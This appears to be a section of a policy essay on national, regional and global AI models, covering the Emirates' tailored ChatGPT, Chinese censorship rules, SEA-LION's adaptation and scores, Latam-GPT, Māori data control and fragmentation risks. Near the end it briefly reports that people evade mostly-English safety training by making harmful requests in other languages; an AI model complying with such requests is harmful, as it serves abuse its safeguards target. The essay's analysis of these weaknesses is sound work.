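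*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in February that OpenAI and G42 were preparing a ChatGPT for the Emirati government. It would speak the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on it said the state hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. G42's chairman is the Emirati president's brother and the country's national security adviser. OpenAI planned to adapt the model through post-training. It would keep offering the global ChatGPT to the public, with changes where Emirati law required them.

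On the same day, OpenAI published its rules for localisation in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). Localisation may change a model's language or tone, but "it cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, the answer must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. For example, political parties are illegal in the Emirates. Under these rules, ChatGPT could discuss this ban in a formal and deferential tone, but it could not claim that parties exist or omit the subject without telling the user.

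These promises may not cover a chatbot that G42 runs for civil servants, because OpenAI makes them for products that it offers directly to consumers. OpenAI's broader "red lines" apply to every deployment and forbid manipulation and eroding participation in civic processes, but a model could still favour the monarchy's view without clearly crossing them. OpenAI also says that localised AI should reflect "cultural norms and values", which leaves room for disagreement about how to distinguish a country's values from its government's preferences.

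The partnership grew further on 2 November 2026, when Abu Dhabi organisations signed four agreements with OpenAI. The state news agency's account, in Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), does not mention a tailored ChatGPT. One project helps officials check permit applications against the emirate's regulations, beginning with food imports. Each check can be traced to a rule, and officials make the final decision. A separate five-year agreement will bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools (Stanciuc, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, 2026).

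The claim about the monarchy's political line therefore still rests on one anonymous source. Schools would be a better place to look for a political line, because teaching history might require one and checking food imports doesn't. The Emirates has unusual bargaining power, because an investment company backed by G42 owns shares in OpenAI. A poorer country that asked for its own ChatGPT might not get the same attention.

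### State values in China, Russia and Taiwan

China's rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to "uphold the core socialist values". The official list has twelve values, including democracy, freedom, equality and patriotism. Most Swiss people would probably approve of nearly all of them. But the Communist Party decides what they mean in China, and who interprets such a list matters more than its wording.

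In China, companies must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before they offer the public a service that could influence opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, a company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse, of which it must refuse at least 95%, and 500 that it should answer, of which it may refuse no more than 5%. The second set has to include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a model must give acceptable answers about politics to pass, rather than refuse to discuss it.

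In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. The gap remained when the researchers asked in English, which suggests that censored Chinese training text does not fully explain it and that developers trained or filtered the models to avoid these subjects.

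These controls do not seem to have made Chinese models broadly Chinese in culture. Luther and Brown found that DeepSeek's default values were closer to Americans' values than to Chinese people's. A government can apparently control what a model says about Tiananmen Square while its answers about work and family remain fairly American. If so, "core socialist values" is mainly a rule about politics, and China is a poor example of a state protecting its culture through AI.

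In 2023, Vladimir Putin complained that Western models were biased and sometimes ignored or "cancelled" Russian culture. He called a foreign monopoly on such systems in Russia unacceptable. The state-controlled bank Sberbank and the technology company Yandex offer Russian models.

Taiwan has used a state-backed model for the opposite purpose, to keep another state's values out. In October 2023 Academia Sinica, the national research academy, withdrew an experimental model that had named Xi Jinping as the country's leader. Its developers had started from Meta's Llama 2 and trained it further on data that included Chinese material. That further training probably caused the answer, since the base model was American. The following April, Taiwan's science council released TAIDE, which avoided the cost of pretraining by also starting from Llama 2 but was further trained on Taiwanese text.

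### Differences within a country

A state is a government with a territory, a nation is a people who feel they belong together, and a culture is a shared way of life. Their boundaries often differ, but all these projects treat a country as if it had one set of values. About nine in ten residents of the Emirates are foreigners, so a model with Emirati values would not represent most of the people there. Arabic is an official language in more than twenty states. Māori groups in New Zealand want control of their own language data, which they would not necessarily get from a national model.

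A national average hides large differences in values among a country's people. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies of cultural values and found that about 80% of the variation was within countries and 20% between them. Part of that 80% is noise, because people answer questionnaires inconsistently, but the real differences within countries are still large.

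Given these proportions, and assuming that individual scores and country averages both roughly follow a bell curve, the averages of two countries picked at random would typically differ by about half of the standard deviation within a country. A random person from the more individualist country would then be more individualist than a random person from the other only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if nationality made no difference. For countries at opposite extremes, the figure could exceed 90%. The case for national values is therefore much stronger for some pairs of countries than for others.

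For most people, then, nationality is a weak guide to what they want from a chatbot. The Indian woman who wants to keep her job may have more in common with a Swiss woman in the same position than with her father-in-law. Still, a model needs a default when a user hasn't mentioned her values, and the average values in her country may be a better starting point than the American average.

### Governments, companies and consent

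Someone has to choose that default, and a government may choose the values that keep it in power. It could then present those values as the nation's culture and promote them through a chatbot that people consult in private about their marriages, faith or politics. Even a government with good intentions may leave such a system to a worse successor.

Supporters of national models reply that nobody elected OpenAI or Alibaba either. Schlag calls the current situation "undemocratic" because a few private companies, mainly American and Chinese, hold the power, and "whoever controls the development controls how the AI behaves". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also warns against training models to obey or refuse instructions according to the company's own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But OpenAI still decides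 what its models refuse, and Swiss voters have no say in those decisions.

This reply is a good argument against leaving everything to foreign companies, but it doesn't justify giving every state the same power. People who dislike a company's chatbot can switch if there are others to choose from, but a government can ban the others and punish people for what they ask. China restricts foreign chatbots and controls domestic ones, so its citizens have few legal ways to compare answers. In a democracy where people are free to use any model they like, a public model adds a choice, and the danger of capture is much smaller.

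Switzerland is a democracy that holds national votes several times a year, but neither its voters nor its parliament approved the Charter that sets out the model's values. A group of researchers wrote it, and about 140 people answered questions about it. Publishing everything lets critics find such weaknesses, but Ning Wang, an ethicist at the University of Zurich, argues that transparency cannot settle who has the authority to decide (SATW's *Ethics cannot be an afterthought*). She wants people outside the technical team to share in decisions about data and goals, and to have ways to challenge those decisions. The team could involve the public before it trains Apertus 2.0, which is due in 2027.

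## Models shared by a region, a language community or the world

Many languages cross national borders, and many countries are too small or too poor to train a good model alone. Singapore, which has about six million people and four official languages, has built its best-known language models for Southeast Asia as a whole.

### SEA-LION

AI Singapore, a state-funded research programme, launched the SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) family of open-weight models in November 2023, according to its *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges*. SEA-LION shares a budget of 70 million Singapore dollars (about US$54 million) with a second national model. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan (2025), a senior minister of state, described SEA-LION as a base model that understands the region and said it was not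 a frontier model.

AI Singapore trained the first version from scratch, but it was small, with at most 7 billion parameters. Every later version has started from another developer's open-weight model.

| SEA-LION version | Released | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2023 | none |
| 2 | 2024 | Llama 3 (Meta) |
| 3 | 2024 | Llama 3.1 (Meta), Gemma 2 (Google) |
| 4 | from August 2025 | Gemma 3 (Google), Qwen3 (Alibaba), Apertus (Switzerland) |
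| 4.5 | May 2026 | Qwen 3.6 (Alibaba), Gemma 4 (Google) |
| 4.8 | September 2026 | Nemotron 3 (NVIDIA) |

AI Singapore has built its SEA-LION models on base models from several suppliers. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a third version that used both Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The first model of the fourth version also used Gemma, and one based on Alibaba's Qwen appeared months later. In November 2025, TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) presented the fourth version as a move from an American supplier to a Chinese one. This is partly right, because newer versions have stopped using Llama, but they still use other American models. LLM Reference's catalogue entry, *SEA-LION Models by AI Singapore*, lists a fifth version from November 2026 with bases from Alibaba, NVIDIA and Google.

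AI Singapore's technical report *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) explains how the team adapted NVIDIA's models. The team first continued pretraining them on text in Burmese, Indonesian, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese and some smaller languages such as Javanese and Balinese, mixed with English, code and reasoning exercises. The larger model, which has 120 billion parameters, was trained on 33.5 billion tokens at this stage. The team then had it answer prompts in English and Southeast Asian languages, and used a much bigger NVIDIA model's score for each token to train it towards what the bigger model would have written. Finally, the team merged the result with NVIDIA's finished model.

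All this took about 8,700 hours of chip time. At $3 an hour, that comes to roughly $26,000, not counting staff, data or failed experiments. Almost any government could afford it, because NVIDIA had already paid for the original pretraining.

SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own set of tests, covers seven languages. Native speakers help write the tests. A score of 0 means a model did no better than guessing. The table compares the larger model with Nemotron 3 Super, the NVIDIA model it came from.

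| Language | All tests: NVIDIA | All tests: SEA-LION | Culture: NVIDIA | Culture: SEA-LION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 5 | 31 | 0 | 38 |
| Filipino | 67 | 71 | 53 | 72 |
| Indonesian | 71 | 73 | 49 | 68 |
| Malay | 69 | 73 | 41 | 55 |
| Tamil | 22 | 56 | 19 | 47 |
| Thai | 57 | 69 | 50 | 62 |
| Vietnamese | 55 | 70 | 35 | 51 |
| Average | 49 | 63 | – | – |

These results are much better than those of the adapted Thai and Nordic models that Chae and colleagues tested. The gains were largest in Burmese and Tamil, where NVIDIA's model had been close to useless. But the smaller SEA-LION, with 30 billion parameters, raised the average score only from 47 to 52, and it scored lower than its base model on culture in Thai and Tamil.

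The team compared its new models only with NVIDIA's, so it is unclear how they compare with frontier models. Earlier rankings came from the companies that supplied the base models. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* put the Gemma 3 version fourth out of 55 models on SEA-HELM, and first for Tamil and Filipino. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM* put the Qwen version first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters, a category that excludes the frontier models most people use.

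A foreign base model can also process regional languages less efficiently. NVIDIA's method of splitting text into tokens produces about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION method did. A Tamil document therefore takes more computation to process, and less of it fits into the model at once. AI Singapore kept NVIDIA's method because replacing it would have meant changing parts of the pretrained model, but it thinks the method limits how much training on more Tamil text can help.

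### Local values on a foreign base

Mark Pereira, who runs partnerships for SEA-LION, argues that some Southeast Asian values differ from those of the big companies' models. Thian writes in *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* that native speakers check SEA-LION's answers and that AI Singapore has built a separate safety filter for the region.

The evidence for local values is weaker than for local languages. In version 4.8, an American model rated the quality of answers, much as a Chinese model did for Switzerland's Apertus. SEA-HELM's cultural tests mostly measure whether a model understands how local things relate to one another. The Filipino tests come closer to measuring values because they include everyday situations in which a model must respond in ways Filipinos would find appropriate. The model's score on those tests rose from 53 to 72, which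 is the best sign that adaptation changed more than its knowledge.

A SEA-LION model built on Qwen could have inherited some of the evasiveness on political questions that Pan and Xu found in Chinese models. This matters in Vietnam, the Philippines and Malaysia, which all dispute China's claims in the South China Sea. SEA-HELM has no category for political disputes, so a model could score well and still be evasive about them. Governments that plan to use the model in schools should first test it on questions about these disputes.

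AI Singapore is unusually well placed to run that test. It has adapted Chinese, American and Swiss base models for the same region, so it could ask them all the same questions about marriage, hierarchy and disputed islands. If the answers differed by base model, that would suggest values from the original training survive adaptation. The comparison would be imperfect because the models were adapted differently. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), the fourth version's Gemma model was trained on about 500 billion additional tokens in eleven languages, and its Qwen model on about 100 billion in seven. The comparison would still be more informative than one between models from unrelated companies.

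A single set of values also suits a region poorly. Indonesia is mostly Muslim, Thailand mostly Buddhist and the Philippines mostly Catholic, and their average views on divorce or alcohol probably differ more than those of many neighbouring European countries. SEA-LION makes more sense as a shared base that each country can adapt. Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models* describes how Indonesia's Sahabat-AI already uses it this way. The same article says that Malaysia's ILMU is the only model in the region whose makers chose to build from scratch. This costs them more, but a foreign developer cannot disrupt their work by changing its licence.

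### Pooled projects in Europe and Latin America

OpenEuroLLM is the European Union's attempt to pool the work of training models from scratch. It began in February 2025 with €37.4 million for three years, of which the EU's Digital Europe programme provides €20.6 million. Twenty universities, companies and computing centres take part, led by Charles University in Prague. They aim to cover all 24 official EU languages and those of candidate countries. They planned to have first versions in mid-2026 and final ones in 2028. The early releases were small single-language models, which help researchers compare training data but are of little use to the public.

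Mistral, a private company in Paris, raised €1.7 billion in a September 2025 funding round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. That is about 45 times OpenEuroLLM's whole budget. Mistral has given Europe a serious AI company and several strong open-weight models, but the models don't have obviously European values. In Luther and Brown's test, Mistral's model was no better than the American ones at answering as French people would.

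Latam-GPT has far less money, with a direct budget of about $550,000, mostly from the region's development bank. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence coordinates the project, and the government presented the model in February 2026. Fulcrum counts 60 participating institutions in 15 countries. They contributed material that global companies may never have collected, such as court decisions from Buenos Aires and Colombian school textbooks, according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025). Several Chilean municipalities were already testing the model to reduce school dropout. The team started from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and trained it on another 300 billion tokens in Spanish, Portuguese and English.

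It is hard to say whether this worked. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions about the culture of 20 Latin American countries, but leaves Latam-GPT's scores blank pending a test of the official release. One question is on which day of the month Argentines and their neighbours eat gnocchi (the 29th). Every model tested did worse on Latin American questions than on similar ones about Spain, which supports the complaint that global models cover the region poorly even in a language they handle well.

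Mistral's largest model scored highest on the Latin American questions in Spanish, at 85.4%. PatagonIA, which specialises in Chilean Spanish, scored 82.0%. Karmim and colleagues say PatagonIA does not beat mid-sized general models, though their own figures put it half a point ahead of GPT-4.1 mini. A model from a French company with no particular duty to Latin America still did better than a specialist from the region. Latam-GPT's extra training data may change that, but its supporters need to publish the comparison.

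### Cultures without a state of their own

Africa has roughly 2,000 languages, and governments will pay for models in very few of them. Hausa, for example, has tens of millions of speakers, mainly in Nigeria and Niger, but both countries have many other languages to support.

In 2024 Lelapa AI, a start-up in Johannesburg, released InkubaLM, a model with only 0.4 billion parameters. Lelapa trained it from scratch on five African languages (Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, isiXhosa and isiZulu), along with some English and French. In Lelapa's tests, the model was better than many larger open models at judging whether a text was positive or negative, and roughly level with them at translation and answering questions. A model this small can run on cheap hardware with a poor internet connection, which matters more to many users than its global ranking.

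Members of Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, argue that speakers should do this work themselves because they notice mistakes that a foreign team would miss and have a reason to continue when the work earns no money. Local projects also keep skills and income in Africa. But local models are not necessarily the most capable. In the first edition of IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages released in 2024, the top open model reached only 58% of the performance of GPT-4o, an American model.

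Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, cares more about control. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading sentences, and in ten days about 2,500 people contributed some 300 hours of speech. It used the recordings to train a speech recognition system that it says transcribes te reo Māori, the Māori language, with 92% accuracy. A version for speakers who switch between Māori and English reaches 82%.

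Te Hiku keeps the recordings on its own systems and regards itself as their guardian rather than their owner. Anyone who wants to use them has to ask, and the licence allows only uses that benefit Māori and forbids surveillance. Te Hiku chose not to release the data openly because it expected large companies to profit most from a free collection and then sell the language back to its speakers. This approach gives Māori people a say that a national model from Wellington might not, and it requires very little hardware. Te Hiku decided what its system was for, even though it used NVIDIA's chips and open-source software to train it.

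Te Hiku controls only its own collection. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition system whose training data included more than 1,300 hours of Māori speech from the web. Te Hiku's staff objected that nobody had asked the speakers for permission. A licence can keep companies from obtaining recordings, but it cannot protect what is already public. Governments would have to do that through copyright or data law.

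### The case for a shared global model

Supporters of global models can point out that a model doesn't need to come from a place to serve it well. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) tested models in Arabic and found that open models trained or adapted specifically for the language did worse than general multilingual ones. The best open model was Alibaba's Qwen. *HELM Arabic* notes that the gap may exist because the newest Arabic model family was more than a year old. But that is also a weakness of specialist projects, since a small team that releases one model every two years will usually be comparing it with much newer ones.

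Aya is a deliberately global project run by the research arm of Cohere, a Canadian AI company. About 3,000 volunteers in 119 countries helped to write and check training examples for the first Aya model, which Cohere released in February 2024. The model handled 101 languages, about half of which had received little attention in earlier open models. The project gave speakers of many languages a role that a single government would have struggled to organise.

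Later versions covered only 23 languages, because spreading one model's limited capacity across a hundred languages made it worse at each. In February 2026 Cohere expanded again to about 70 languages with Tiny Aya, a family of small models with separate versions tuned for different regions. So even a project meant to serve everyone found reasons to make regional models, though it could share most of the work between them.

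Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, made the best-known argument for sharing. He expected people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and thought it would be dangerous if those assistants all came from a few companies on the American west coast. He argued that a democracy needs many assistants, just as it needs many newspapers. But he didn't think each country should train a model from scratch, because people everywhere could adapt a strong model to their own languages and values if a company published its weights.

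Meta no longer holds this view as firmly. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open-source AI "the path forward". A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. LeCun left to found his own company. In April 2026 Meta released a new flagship model, Muse Spark, without publishing its weights, though it said it hoped to open future versions. Latam-GPT's team built its model on Llama and cannot assume that Meta will keep supplying better versions.

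LeCun's argument still holds despite Meta's change of mind, as long as other companies keep publishing good models. Alibaba, Google and NVIDIA have all done so, and SEA-LION has used models from all three. But they publish them for commercial reasons and could stop, as Meta did, so a country that relies on them needs more than one supplier.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that real sovereignty means owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's people. He was promoting an American programme that exports chips, models and applications as a package. He has a point when a hospital needs accurate diagnoses, because an accurate foreign model helps patients more than a less accurate domestic one. However, a country that owns the chips still can't change, or even inspect, a closed model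 that runs on them.

Kratsios's definition also omits values, although his own government cares about them. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed one order to promote AI exports and another to stop federal agencies from buying what he called "woke" models. The second order covers only federal purchases, but if AI companies adjust their main models to win those contracts, foreign customers will get the adjusted models too. If the US government may reject a model because of its values, it is hard to see why the Indonesian government should not do the same.

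### Fragmentation and dependence

People who worry about a world of many national and regional models usually call the danger fragmentation, a term that covers several largely unrelated fears.

One concern is that countries will waste money by repeating each other's work. Some of this happens in Southeast Asia, where *OpenSeal* lists SEA-LION, Sailor 2 and SeaLLM 3 as separate projects with overlapping languages. The waste is small when teams start from an existing model, as these did, but it grows when several governments each pay for the chips to pretrain a large model. Publishing data helps more than merging the projects would, and AI Singapore has put its training data and tests online for others to use.

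Another fear is that different publics will learn different facts. A government that controls the only legal chatbot can make this happen. But a single global model may also give different answers depending on the language of the question, as Guey and colleagues found for disputed inventions.

A global model can also leave out local facts. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) compared search engines with four language models that could search the web, using questions about events in the region. It found that the models used less local and less diverse news than the search engines did. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may search better. If they don't, people in Lima and Santiago may increasingly get news about their own countries from the same few foreign outlets.

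Uneven safety is a drawback of spreading development across many small groups. Small teams have less money to test for dangerous behaviour, and Chae and colleagues found that adapted models were less safe than the model they came from. FriendliAI's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT (Instruct model)* reproduces the model card for the Qwen-based SEA-LION, which states that the developers had not aligned the model for safety. A regional body could reasonably require tests before a public service uses such a model.

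Global models are also safer in some languages than in others. Most companies do their safety training largely in English, and Pereira says that people get around it by making harmful requests in other languages. SEA-HELM tests whether a model can recognise unsafe or culturally inappropriate text. NVIDIA's larger model scored 0 in both Burmese and Tamil. AI Singapore's training raised the Burmese score to 10 and the Tamil score to 66, but it lowered the Indonesian score from 55 to 49 and the Filipino score from 45 to 42.

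Relying on a few shared models also has dangers. Brookings describes how ChatGPT once translated "asylum" into Haitian Creole with a word that does not exist. If a border agency, a refugee's lawyer and the court all used ChatGPT, the mistake could pass through every stage unnoticed. A second model might catch it if the two were built independently. Ten national models adapted from the same version of Qwen could share many errors, so for catching mistakes, the number of independent base models matters more than the number of countries with their own model.

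Countries that rely on one or two suppliers also rely on the American and Chinese governments, which can restrict exports or press companies to change their models. Countries without a strong model of their own still have some power over the companies. After Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, let users make sexualised images of women and children in late December 2025, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines banned it. Fulcrum reports that they lifted the bans only after xAI had restricted the feature. They could block Grok because their citizens had plenty of other chatbots to use, but it would be much harder to block the only good one.
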